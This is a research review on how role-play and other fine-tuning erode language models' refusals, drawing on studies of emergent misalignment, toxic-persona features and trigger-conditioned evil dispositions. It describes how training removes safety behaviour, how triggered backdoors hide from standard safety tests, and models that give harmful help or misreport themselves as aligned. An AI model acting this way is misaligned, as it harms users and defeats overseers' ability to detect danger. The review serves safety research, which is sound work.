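Random labelling errors are unlikely to have created the decline in safety scores. If villain dialogue does lower those scores, putting Bruno Antony with the heroes and Jackie Moon with the villains makes the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. Such errors are a bigger problem for claims about particular traits. The claim that villains lose more safety could mean that murderers do, or rude characters, or characters whom a researcher expected to produce harmful text, because a single yes-or-no label covers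 all three. The label also leaves no room for moral ambiguity. Tang and colleagues counted Rorschach and Bickle as villains and Deadpool as a non-villain, so their results don't show whether ambiguous characters reduce safety less than outright villains do.

In a better test, several people would give each character separate ratings for cruelty, rudeness and lawbreaking, without seeing the safety results. Researchers would then check which rating best predicts the safety loss.

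### Risk coupling

Tang and colleagues also argue that risk depends on the pairing of a character with a question, so a villain isn't equally risky in every conversation. They use the term "risk coupling" for the way particular questions set off a villain's prejudices, aggression or extreme views, usually because the questions touch that villain's own story. Provoking the character or arguing with it can have the same effect. In their example, a model playing the Joker gives bomb instructions because the scene calls for them. Having the Joker sort a list of numbers would be harmless. Their training method, ADMP, tries to detect the dangerous pairings.

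Tang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a conversation with Lecter. When a user asked for his favourite dish, a model with plain role-play fine-tuning named veal stew. When the user asked how he would deal with a computer scientist he meant to kill, the model described winning the man's trust, extracting what he knew and disposing of him discreetly. They call this unsafe operational detail, which seems overstated because the reply names no method. The reply does show the model going along with a murder plot because it suits the character.

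Risk coupling is plausible, but Tang and colleagues report no test that separates it from a simpler explanation. Questions about a murderer's story tend to be about murder, and those are riskier whoever answers them. A test could put the same bomb question to the Joker and to a villain with no connection to bombs, and compare how often each gives usable help.

Coupling also can't explain the whole loss. The harmful requests in the standard refusal tests weren't written with Freddy Krueger in mind, yet the model trained to play him refused fewer than a quarter of them. Scores also fell on SafetyBench, whose questions aren't about RoleBench's villains. If coupling is real, it adds to this general loss, and a developer who tests a villain only with standard lists of harmful requests will underestimate the risk, because those lists leave out the questions that the character's fans are most likely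 to ask.

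## Ordinary training data with no character in it

Experiments that fine-tune models on harmless data with no characters in it give an idea of how much of the safety loss from training on villain roles comes from fine-tuning itself. In these experiments, models lost anywhere from almost none to most of their refusals, depending on the data, the training method and the test.

### Early measurements

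Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers. The share of the model's replies to HEx-PHI requests that received the worst harmfulness grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rate from 0.6% to 12.1%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rose more, from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca.

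They also tried ten examples that gave the model a new identity as an assistant that obeys every instruction. None of the ten had harmful content, but the rate rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama 2. Giving the original models the same identity in a system prompt had not overcome their refusals. The obedient assistant is a kind of character, but it isn't cruel or menacing, so training on a trait other than villainy can remove most refusals.

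Some harmless examples also damage safety more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on different sets of 100 examples. After training on random Alpaca examples, the model gave harmful answers to 13.0% of AdvBench requests. After training on harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal representations, the rate was 71.0%, slightly higher than after training on openly harmful examples (65.8%). Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths problems.

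He et al. then rewrote the answers in the random examples as lists, keeping the same questions and the same number of examples. The rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This 42.5-point increase from changing the layout is about as large as the gap between the models trained on Gaston and Stephen Hawking.

### A hundred examples or five thousand

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They first gave some copies extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced harmful answers to 0%. The table shows the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

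| Model | Before | Full-parameter, 100 | Full-parameter, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| with 256 extra refusals | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| with 10,000 extra refusals | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| with 256 extra refusals | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
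| with 10,000 extra refusals | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Under full-parameter training, 100 examples reduced safety about as much as 5,000, and extra refusal training beforehand gave little protection. But the training settings were harsh and also reduced Llama's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would probably discard the model trained on 5,000 examples regardless of which requests it refused.

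These rates are also much higher than the 25.9% that He and colleagues had measured earlier on Llama-3-8B, using the same number of random Alpaca examples and passes and the same batch size and learning rate. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different requests. He and colleagues also counted only replies with the worst grade, while Guo and colleagues counted every reply the judge called unsafe. Choices like these can apparently change the measured loss threefold.

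LoRA usually does less damage, at least with small datasets. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 Alpaca examples. The average harmfulness of the model's replies to AdvBench rose from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, trained the same model on Alpaca with LoRA and attacked it with three kinds of jailbreak. The average success rate rose from 18.8% to 20.4%, compared with 42.5% and 61.7% after training on two harmful datasets. Their scores differ in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests they used 80 test requests. If so, training on Alpaca made at most two more requests succeed for any one attack. They stopped each run once the training loss reached a set value, so the training may have been brief.

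Not every LoRA result is this mild. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B after LoRA training on school maths problems.

### Conflict with safety training, or any change at all

One explanation is gradient conflict. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it moves the weights. Suppose a model takes one small step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a harmless example $z$, and its weights go from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. He and colleagues approximate the effect on a harmful answer $h$ as

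$$\ell(h;\theta)-\ell(h;\theta')\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(h),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, which is low when the model finds an answer probable. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the right-hand side is positive, and training on $z$ also makes $h$ more likely.

On the similarity scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Lists scored 0.05, school maths 0.01 and random Alpaca examples about −0.04. These scores fit the greater damage from lists and maths, but the negative score implies that random examples should have made harmful answers less likely. They instead raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 13%, so conflict at the start of training can't be the whole explanation.

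Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. In one setting, the model gave harmful answers 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after training on random examples. They ran six comparisons, using three versions of the model and two ways of ranking the examples. The least conflicting examples did less damage than random ones in five comparisons and more in the sixth (70.6% against 63.4%). The rate of harmful answers stayed above 52% in all six, so at least about two thirds of the damage remained.

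They attribute the remainder to generic drift, meaning that almost any change to the weights can disturb refusals. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, they approximate the departure from the original refusal behaviour as

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's replies to harmful requests are to moving the weights in each direction. Here, moving the weights forwards or backwards along a sensitive direction does the same damage, and moving them twice as far does four times as much. Harmless data can therefore weaken safety just by moving the weights along a direction that refusals depend on, even if nothing in the data opposes safety training.

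Guo and colleagues found that this sensitivity was unusually concentrated for refusals. The most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This may be why fine-tuning weakens refusals before it damages knowledge.

### The opening words of a reply

A model that has drifted still seems able to recognize a harmful request. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general but doesn't impair its perception of harm. Guo and colleagues found that starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without changing the weights.

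They also brought harmful answers back to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have started refusing too much, and the question-answering benchmarks they used to check its general abilities wouldn't necessarily reveal that. When Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 varied and repeated refusals, it also refused 66.5% of innocent requests.

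Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the trained one and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model computes its next word from that state. The copy would therefore carry over nearly all of the difference wherever in the network it arose.

The opening-phrase result is the most relevant to role-play, because a model trained on a character learns to begin every reply in that character's voice. RoleBench's Hannibal Lecter, for example, opens with "Three, my dear". If refusals depend heavily on their first few words, a character's tone could weaken them by changing those words. An easy test would be to give the models trained on Freddy Krueger and Gaston an apologetic opening.

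The variety of styles in the training data may also matter. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), training on list-style data raised harmful answers the most, and training on diverse styles raised them the least. A model trained to play one character learns from a single style.

### Questions the model would have refused

Wang, Hu and colleagues reworded innocent questions so that the model, before training, was more inclined to refuse them, and kept the harmless answers. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score to 2.82, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data. In a smaller experiment with identical answers, the score rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as the questions became more likely to draw a refusal. The model appears to have learned to override its own refusals, and this carried over to harmful requests. This effect occurred only when the model couldn't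 rely on a superficial feature of the reworded questions.

Villain data could have this effect by accident. Questions about Freddy's story are often about murder. The original model might refuse some of them, but RoleBench includes an answer to each. However, only about 200 of the 1,700 questions for each character are about the character. A smaller Llama model failed to refuse 4% of AdvBench prompts after training on ordinary data, 11% when a tenth of the data came from the reworded set, and 94% when all of it did. Questions about murder might therefore add several percentage points to Freddy's safety loss, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

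The toxicity of villain dialogue is another possible cause of the safety loss. Across their six datasets, Pandey and colleagues found that more toxic training data went with more successful attacks, with a correlation of about 0.7. They report a p-value of 0.001, which is about what that correlation would give with 18 independent results (six datasets times three attacks). With only six, the p-value would be about 0.1. The two openly harmful datasets were also far more toxic than the everyday, engineering and legal ones, so the correlation may show only that training on openly harmful data makes attacks more successful. It is weak evidence about the effect of villain dialogue such as Gaston's sneering.

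### How much of a villain's loss could be generic

The closest available comparison is between two LoRA studies, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Wang, Hu and colleagues, which trained the same parts of the attention layers at the same learning rate. After 1,000 updates on ordinary Alpaca data, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to refuse 4% of AdvBench prompts. The ten character models, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, failed to refuse an average of 12.25% after far fewer updates, up from 1.5% before training. If the two models started at similar rates, ordinary data would explain about 2.5 points of that 10.7-point increase, or roughly a quarter. However, the models differ in size, and one team identified refusals by searching replies for refusal phrases while the other used GPT-4o.

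For full-parameter training, Hawking's model gives a rough limit on the generic loss from fine-tuning. It went through the same training as the villains' models and lost only 2.5 points. If every dataset caused the same fixed loss, that loss would be under 4% of Freddy's 67.9 points, unless Hawking's character also protects refusals. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca run suggests a higher figure. Its 16-point rise in harmful answers would be about a quarter of Freddy's loss, a third of Gaston's, and two thirds of the 24 points that the 95 characters lost on average. The generic loss could therefore matter much more for a typical character than for an extreme villain.

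These figures suggest that generic loss is the smaller part of the safety loss in Freddy's and Gaston's models, but the evidence is limited. The harsher runs by Guo and colleagues produced losses as large as Freddy's without any character in the training data. Generic loss may also vary between characters, because replies further from the model's usual style probably change the weights more. If so, the loss that remains after subtracting a fixed generic amount could still be an effect of style, and the list experiment shows that style alone can have a large effect.

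### A matched control

To separate these effects, researchers would need training sets that differ only in the characters' morals, others that differ only in their style, and one with no character. The number of examples and the length of replies are easy to match, but style is harder. For example, the hazardous and harmless training sets in *SoK* (2025), a paper on security problems in AI coding tools, have 2,000 examples each, with replies that average 62.9 and 63.6 tokens.

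A single model could answer the same questions five times, once plainly and once each as an invented character who is kind and polite, kind and rude, cruel and polite, or cruel and rude. Using invented characters would avoid the model's existing associations with Freddy or Hawking. The replies should match in length, layout and accuracy, and raters who don't know the purpose should confirm that the cruel characters seem equally cruel whether polite or rude. Some questions must also allow a character's morals to affect the answer, since kind and cruel characters with the same manners will sort five numbers in much the same way.

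The replies should also be about equally probable under the original model, because improbable replies tend to require larger changes to the weights. If that is impossible, researchers could at least measure how far the weights moved. Each type would need several characters and several training runs, all with the same settings.

Let $L_0$ be the refusals lost with plain answers, in percentage points, and let $L_{KP}$, $L_{KR}$, $L_{CP}$ and $L_{CR}$ be the losses for the four types of character ($K$ for kind, $C$ for cruel, $P$ for polite, $R$ for rude). The generic share of a rude villain's loss is $L_0/L_{CR}$, and the average effect of cruelty is

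$$\tfrac12\big[(L_{CP}-L_{KP})+(L_{CR}-L_{KR})\big].$$

The same formula gives the average effect of rudeness when cruelty and rudeness are swapped. Suppose fine-tuning on plain answers lowers refusals by 10 points, on kind characters by 12 if they are polite and 30 if they are rude, and on cruel characters by 20 if they are polite and 50 if they are rude. Fine-tuning itself would then account for a fifth of the rude villain's loss. Cruelty would add 14 points to the loss on average and rudeness 24, so a developer could preserve more refusals by making the villain polite than by making him kind.

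## Training on an evil disposition and what it changes inside the model

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When they asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

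One explanation for why training on insecure code affects a model's answers on other subjects would also apply to training on villains. A model trained to predict text can imitate many kinds of speaker, and assistant training makes a helpful one the default. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious or careless speaker than from a helpful one, so the easiest way for training to make such code probable may be to change the default speaker. The new speaker would then answer questions on every other subject too.

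Villain dialogue could have this effect even if no single reply is harmful. Let $V$ be a villainous speaker and $A$ the helpful assistant. Someone who reads $n$ question-and-answer pairs $(u_i, a_i)$ and wants to work out which of the two wrote the answers should update the odds by Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{P(V\mid \text{data})}{P(A\mid \text{data})}=\log\frac{P(V)}{P(A)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(a_i\mid u_i,V)}{p(a_i\mid u_i,A)}.$$

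Weak hints about the speaker can add up over a whole dataset. If each answer is 1% more probable if the speaker is a villain than if he is not, 1,700 answers (about as many as RoleBench has for each character) raise the odds that he is a villain by a factor of about 22 million. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian inference, however, and Gaston's boasts about sorting numbers fit a harmless braggart as well as a villain.

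A model can comply with harmful requests without showing the general malice of emergent misalignment. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that never learned to refuse and will answer almost anything. Wang and colleagues found that it gave misaligned answers to their test questions only 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Training on bad advice made both this model and the safety-trained version broadly malicious, to about the same degree. Evidence about malice therefore doesn't automatically explain why a model trained to play a villain refuses less.

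### Evil answers to everyday questions

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on a disposition instead of a named character. They collected 6,000 user questions each on health, careers and car maintenance, and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one or one that makes up facts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and, for comparison, on OpenAI's wrong-advice data, which contains errors but was not written to show a particular personality.

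In one health question, a user's ankle hurts after cold showers. The evil answer opens with "Ah, the sweet prospect of your body's betrayal!", correctly mentions poor circulation and inflammation, and recommends letting the problem get worse. The sycophantic answer praises the user lavishly but still suggests seeing a doctor. The fabricated answer attributes the pain to "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and recommends enchanted copper anklets.

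Unlike RoleBench, the evil data is openly malicious. GPT-5 was instructed to write with overt malice and focus on causing suffering, and a filter for harmful content would catch most of the results. By contrast, the model trained to play Gaston learned from correctly sorted numbers. The experiment therefore shows what happens when nearly every training reply expresses ill will toward the user, but it provides little evidence about villain dialogue in which most replies are harmless.

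GPT-4.1-mini scored the trained models in two ways. The misalignment score runs from 0 to 100 and covers intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or clearly unethical acts. Rudeness and factual errors don't count. The trait expression score measures how evil, sycophantic or fabricating a reply is. If the judge gives probability $p_s$ to each whole-number score $s$, then

$$\text{TES}=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100}s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100}p_s}.$$

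Su and colleagues drop a reply if these probabilities add up to less than 0.25, which happens when the judge is more likely to label it a refusal than to score it. The trait score therefore describes only the replies a model gave when it didn't refuse, and doesn't measure how often it refused.

Su and colleagues plot scores for misalignment and evil expression without printing the values. They describe the evil-trained models as scoring markedly higher on both, while the wrong-advice models showed near-zero misalignment and negligible evil expression. The traits also carried over to subjects outside the training data. For example, a model trained on health questions would express its trait in career advice. Evil carried over less strongly than sycophancy or fabrication.

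General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly changed in the evil-trained models but fell in the wrong-advice models. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that evil training changes a model's disposition and leaves its knowledge intact. That seems right, but the result is unsurprising given the training data. The evil answer about the ankle is medically accurate, while the wrong-advice data trains models to give false answers.

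They also tested 100 malicious instructions, each placed inside a prompt that matched the trained disposition. The evil prompt, for example, addressed the model as intellectually superior and free of ethical constraints. A reply counted as a success only if it gave usable harmful help, which is a stricter standard than counting every failure to refuse. The original models gave such help at most 1% of the time. The table shows the rates after training.

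| Trained disposition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 76% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 56% | 45% |
| Fabricating | 72% | 81% |

The fabricating models were almost as easy to exploit as the evil ones, although their training data contained no wish to hurt anyone, so malice was evidently not necessary for the loss. The three dispositions had different prompts, so the rates are not strictly comparable. No model was trained on a kind or neutral character, so some of the loss could come from generic drift.

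Su and colleagues don't report how often the evil-trained models refused plain harmful requests, the measure on which the Freddy Krueger model did so badly. They do mention direct requests that failed on the evil model, so it still refused some.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues made the disposition depend on a trigger, a rare word or short phrase placed before the question. They trained each model on 500 examples with the trigger and malicious answers, and 500 with the same questions, no trigger, and ordinary, helpful answers. Without the trigger, trait scores stayed near their original level and the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With the trigger, trait scores rose sharply. Adding the matching prompt as well led the models to give usable harmful help in 44% to 95% of cases.

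A developer could welcome this, because a villain that appears only with a trigger leaves the assistant mostly intact the rest of the time. But a standard list of harmful requests, sent without the trigger, would make such a model look safe. If a villain model behaves this way, the developer has to test it both in and out of character.

### Why the wrong-advice models scored near zero

The claim that an evil disposition does more damage than wrong advice depends on the near-zero misalignment scores of the models trained on wrong advice. Other studies of the same two models found higher rates. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice and found misaligned answers 23% to 27% of the time. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*,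 Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured 12.6% in a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on bad medical advice. Su and colleagues reused OpenAI's wrong-advice data, which had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in every subject.

Su and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. Model size can't explain it, since the other two studies used the same models. The difference between averages and percentages isn't enough to explain it either. Vetter and colleagues counted the share of answers below an alignment threshold, while a score from 0 to 100 is presumably an average. But if a quarter of Llama's answers had scored 80 and the rest 0, the average would still have been 20.

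The scoring rules are a more plausible explanation. Su and colleagues told their judge to look for evil intent and ignore answers that were merely wrong. Vetter and colleagues had their judge rate alignment more generally, so it might mark a calm recommendation to skip essential medication as misaligned, while Su and colleagues' judge might score the same answer near zero for evil intent. But OpenAI's definition was also strict, and GPT-4o still did badly under it.

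Training length may have contributed. Three passes over 6,000 examples in batches of two come to 9,000 updates, compared with about 340 in Vetter and colleagues' experiment. Such long training may have left models that answered everything with a bland mistake, which would fit their lower MMLU scores. The simplest check would be to score one set of replies under both sets of rules. Until someone does, the wrong-advice models are a poor baseline. The evil-trained models did become malicious, but it is unclear how much more dangerous an evil disposition is than ordinary bad advice.

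### How researchers found a toxic persona inside GPT-4o

If training changes the default speaker, the change should be visible in the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Single numbers in these lists are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i,$$

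where $d_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, $a_i$ is how active it is on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing $h$ accurately while keeping nearly all the $a_i$ at zero. With so few active at once, each feature often turns out to correspond to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, with 2.1 million features, of which only 64 are active on any token. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. For each of the top 1,000, they steered the original model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations, then checked whether its answers became misaligned. They kept the ten features that had the strongest effect while keeping incoherent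 answers at or below 10%.

They named the strongest of these features the "toxic persona". To interpret it, they looked for the texts that activated it most. In ordinary web text, these were usually quotations from morally questionable characters, including wartime German airmen who joked about shooting up mansions. In chat logs, they were often jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt an unscrupulous persona. Steering GPT-4o toward the feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from the feature made them less misaligned. These two results are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

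The evidence linking the feature to morally questionable characters is weaker, because it rests on the researchers' reading of the examples that activate the feature most. The airmen were real people, and some of the other examples are crude satire. The label doesn't distinguish villains from morally ambiguous characters, and the researchers didn't test whether the feature is more active for Hannibal Lecter than for Deadpool.

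Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. This makes it harder to tell whether a villain's tone or morals cause the safety loss. If sarcasm and malice share some features inside the model, training on the replies of a rude but decent character such as Gregory House could also push it toward misalignment. The risk would then come from his tone, but still through a change in the kind of speaker the model imitates.

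The toxic-persona feature also became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer training a villain could in principle monitor the feature and notice a shift that a behavioural test would miss. But some increase would be expected in a model that plays the villain well, and it isn't known how large an increase would indicate a problem.

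Reversing the misalignment took surprisingly little training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level even after longer training, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

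Training on correct, helpful answers would be awkward for a role-play model. If it works by restoring the assistant as the default speaker, it would presumably also make the model worse at playing the villain. The training examples might instead have to show the villain staying in character without doing harm.

### Villain documents and question-and-answer pairs

Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Training on harmful advice increased the activity of features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It reduced the activity of features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. This is the most direct published link between emergent misalignment and refusals. RoleBench filters out refusals and mentions of being an AI, which may push a model trained on it in the same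 direction.

Raising the assistant-identity feature in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 3 27B, steering toward a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while harmful training made at most 35% misaligned. Steering toward random features from the same candidate pool had almost no effect.

To see what such features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. Descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces ranked near the top. They then trained models on two versions of the 1,000 most suitable documents for a feature. In the first, GPT-4o-mini tidied the human-written text while keeping its content and tone, and the document served as the answer to a matching question. In the second,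 GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. A control version used new question-answer pairs based on random documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers at the highest learning rate they used.

| Model | Human-written documents | New pairs from the same documents | New pairs from random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.29% | 6.25% | 3.75% |
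| Gemma 3 27B | 4.58% | 10.42% | 3.96% |

The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. Gemma 3 gave incoherent answers 32% of the time and Gemma 2 73%, so even their few misaligned answers are hard to interpret. The new pairs had more effect and damaged coherence much less. Pairs based on the selected documents did more harm than pairs based on random ones, so content also mattered. The effect is still modest, well below that of openly or subtly harmful advice.

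These results don't show whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording is responsible, because the two changed together. Other experiments suggest that form matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of harmful datasets, for example by turning bad medical advice into code with the same content, or insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. On authorship, OpenAI's results with human-written data are consistent with Vetter and colleagues' results. Real insecure code and poor maths answers hardly activated the toxic-persona feature, and any misaligned answers came mostly from models that had become incoherent.

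RoleBench pairs questions with machine-written answers based on human-written stories. This is close to the training data that produced emergent misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiment, which is a concern for villain role-play. A developer who trains on raw scripts or novels instead might get less emergent misalignment, but the model would probably ramble. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. Role-play fine-tuning does this by design, and the model's pretraining data already includes a great deal about characters like Freddy Krueger.

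RoleBench may have a weaker effect, however, because most of its villain replies are harmless, while Vetter and colleagues selected their pairs partly for how misaligned they were. Training a model on an invented villain with the same traits would help show how much its existing knowledge of the character matters.

Human-like stories can change the assistant as well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 machine-written stories in which one person helps another. In only 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a simulated user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. The model had only written stories about the helper and had never been told to play that role.

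In a further experiment with Kimi-K2.6, helpful characters had one harmless quirk and dismissive characters had another, such as bringing up bees or crows when told not to do something. The assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' quirk more often than the helpful characters' quirk, so the model had learned both and used the one that fitted its current persona.

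This suggests that a villain who merely appears in a story would influence the assistant less than a helpful character who occasionally does harm. Role-play fine-tuning removes most of the protection that the story provides, because the villain's words become the assistant's own replies. Hannibal Lecter's bad traits might also transfer more easily than Freddy's to the model's ordinary conversations, because Lecter answers questions politely and well, as the assistant does. The tone explanation predicts the opposite, that the politer villain does less damage.

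### Doubts about a single evil persona

Some evidence fits poorly with the idea that a model simply becomes a different character. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The trained models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only given an evil system prompt did not show this pattern. A complete switch to an evil persona should affect distant prompts too, so the trained models had probably learned something more specific to prompts resembling the training data.

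If villain training works the same way, the damage should be greatest on questions that resemble the training questions. RoleBench's general questions do not outwardly resemble requests for bomb instructions, yet the models trained on Freddy and Gaston lost many of their refusals. Either the two kinds of question are more similar inside the model than they appear, or something other than emergent misalignment caused the loss.

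Misaligned models also differ in whether they describe themselves as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65% to 97% of the test questions. Developers therefore can't rely on asking a villain model whether it has become dangerous.

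In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training also damages the internal mechanisms a model uses to keep characters apart. Instead of settling on a villain, a model with this damage would be worse at playing any character consistently, including the careful assistant that refuses harmful requests.

To test this, they had models answer each question in a moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 personas, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The measured stability of a persona's repeated answers also fell, by an average of 75% across four models after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of this loss came from fine-tuning in general.

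Costa and Vicente also looked at the activations that 1,000 persona prompts produced in Qwen3-235B. They counted how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupy, using the participation ratio

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it all lies along one, the ratio is 1. Moving every persona the same distance toward evil would leave it unchanged. In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after insecure code, about 7 points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point.

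This is fairly weak evidence for a collapse, but another of their comparisons is harder to reconcile with a simple evil persona. The original models rated care and fairness low when told to play toxic characters, whereas the misaligned models, given no role, mostly rated both highly. OpenAI's quick repair, however, suggests that the helpful assistant is still largely intact inside a misaligned model, since 120 examples probably couldn't rebuild it if it were badly damaged.

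Researchers could test the two accounts on existing role-play models without looking inside them. If training on a villain has only changed the default speaker, a system prompt that asks for the ordinary assistant should bring back most of the refusals. If training has made the characters less distinct, the prompt should restore fewer of them, and the model should also be worse at playing anyone else.

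### Role-play and emergent misalignment compared directly

Sturgeon and colleagues made the only direct comparison between role-play fine-tuning and emergent misalignment, although none of their characters was a villain. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 personas, including Charles Darwin, and separately trained a misaligned version on harmful data. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

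Role-play raised the score of false claims common in the character's era by only 0.05, while the score of false claims about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28 in the misaligned model. The models' behaviour showed the same pattern. When challenged, the role-play models stood by their character's false beliefs 14% of the time, often backing down while still in character, whereas the misaligned model stood by its falsehoods 56% of the time. Giving a role-play model as much training as the misaligned one did not eliminate the difference.

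Models trained with Open Character Training, the more thorough method that Maiya and colleagues used for their assistant personas, scored in between on the probe, at 0.12, but defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. How deeply a character changes a model may therefore depend on the training method as well as the character.

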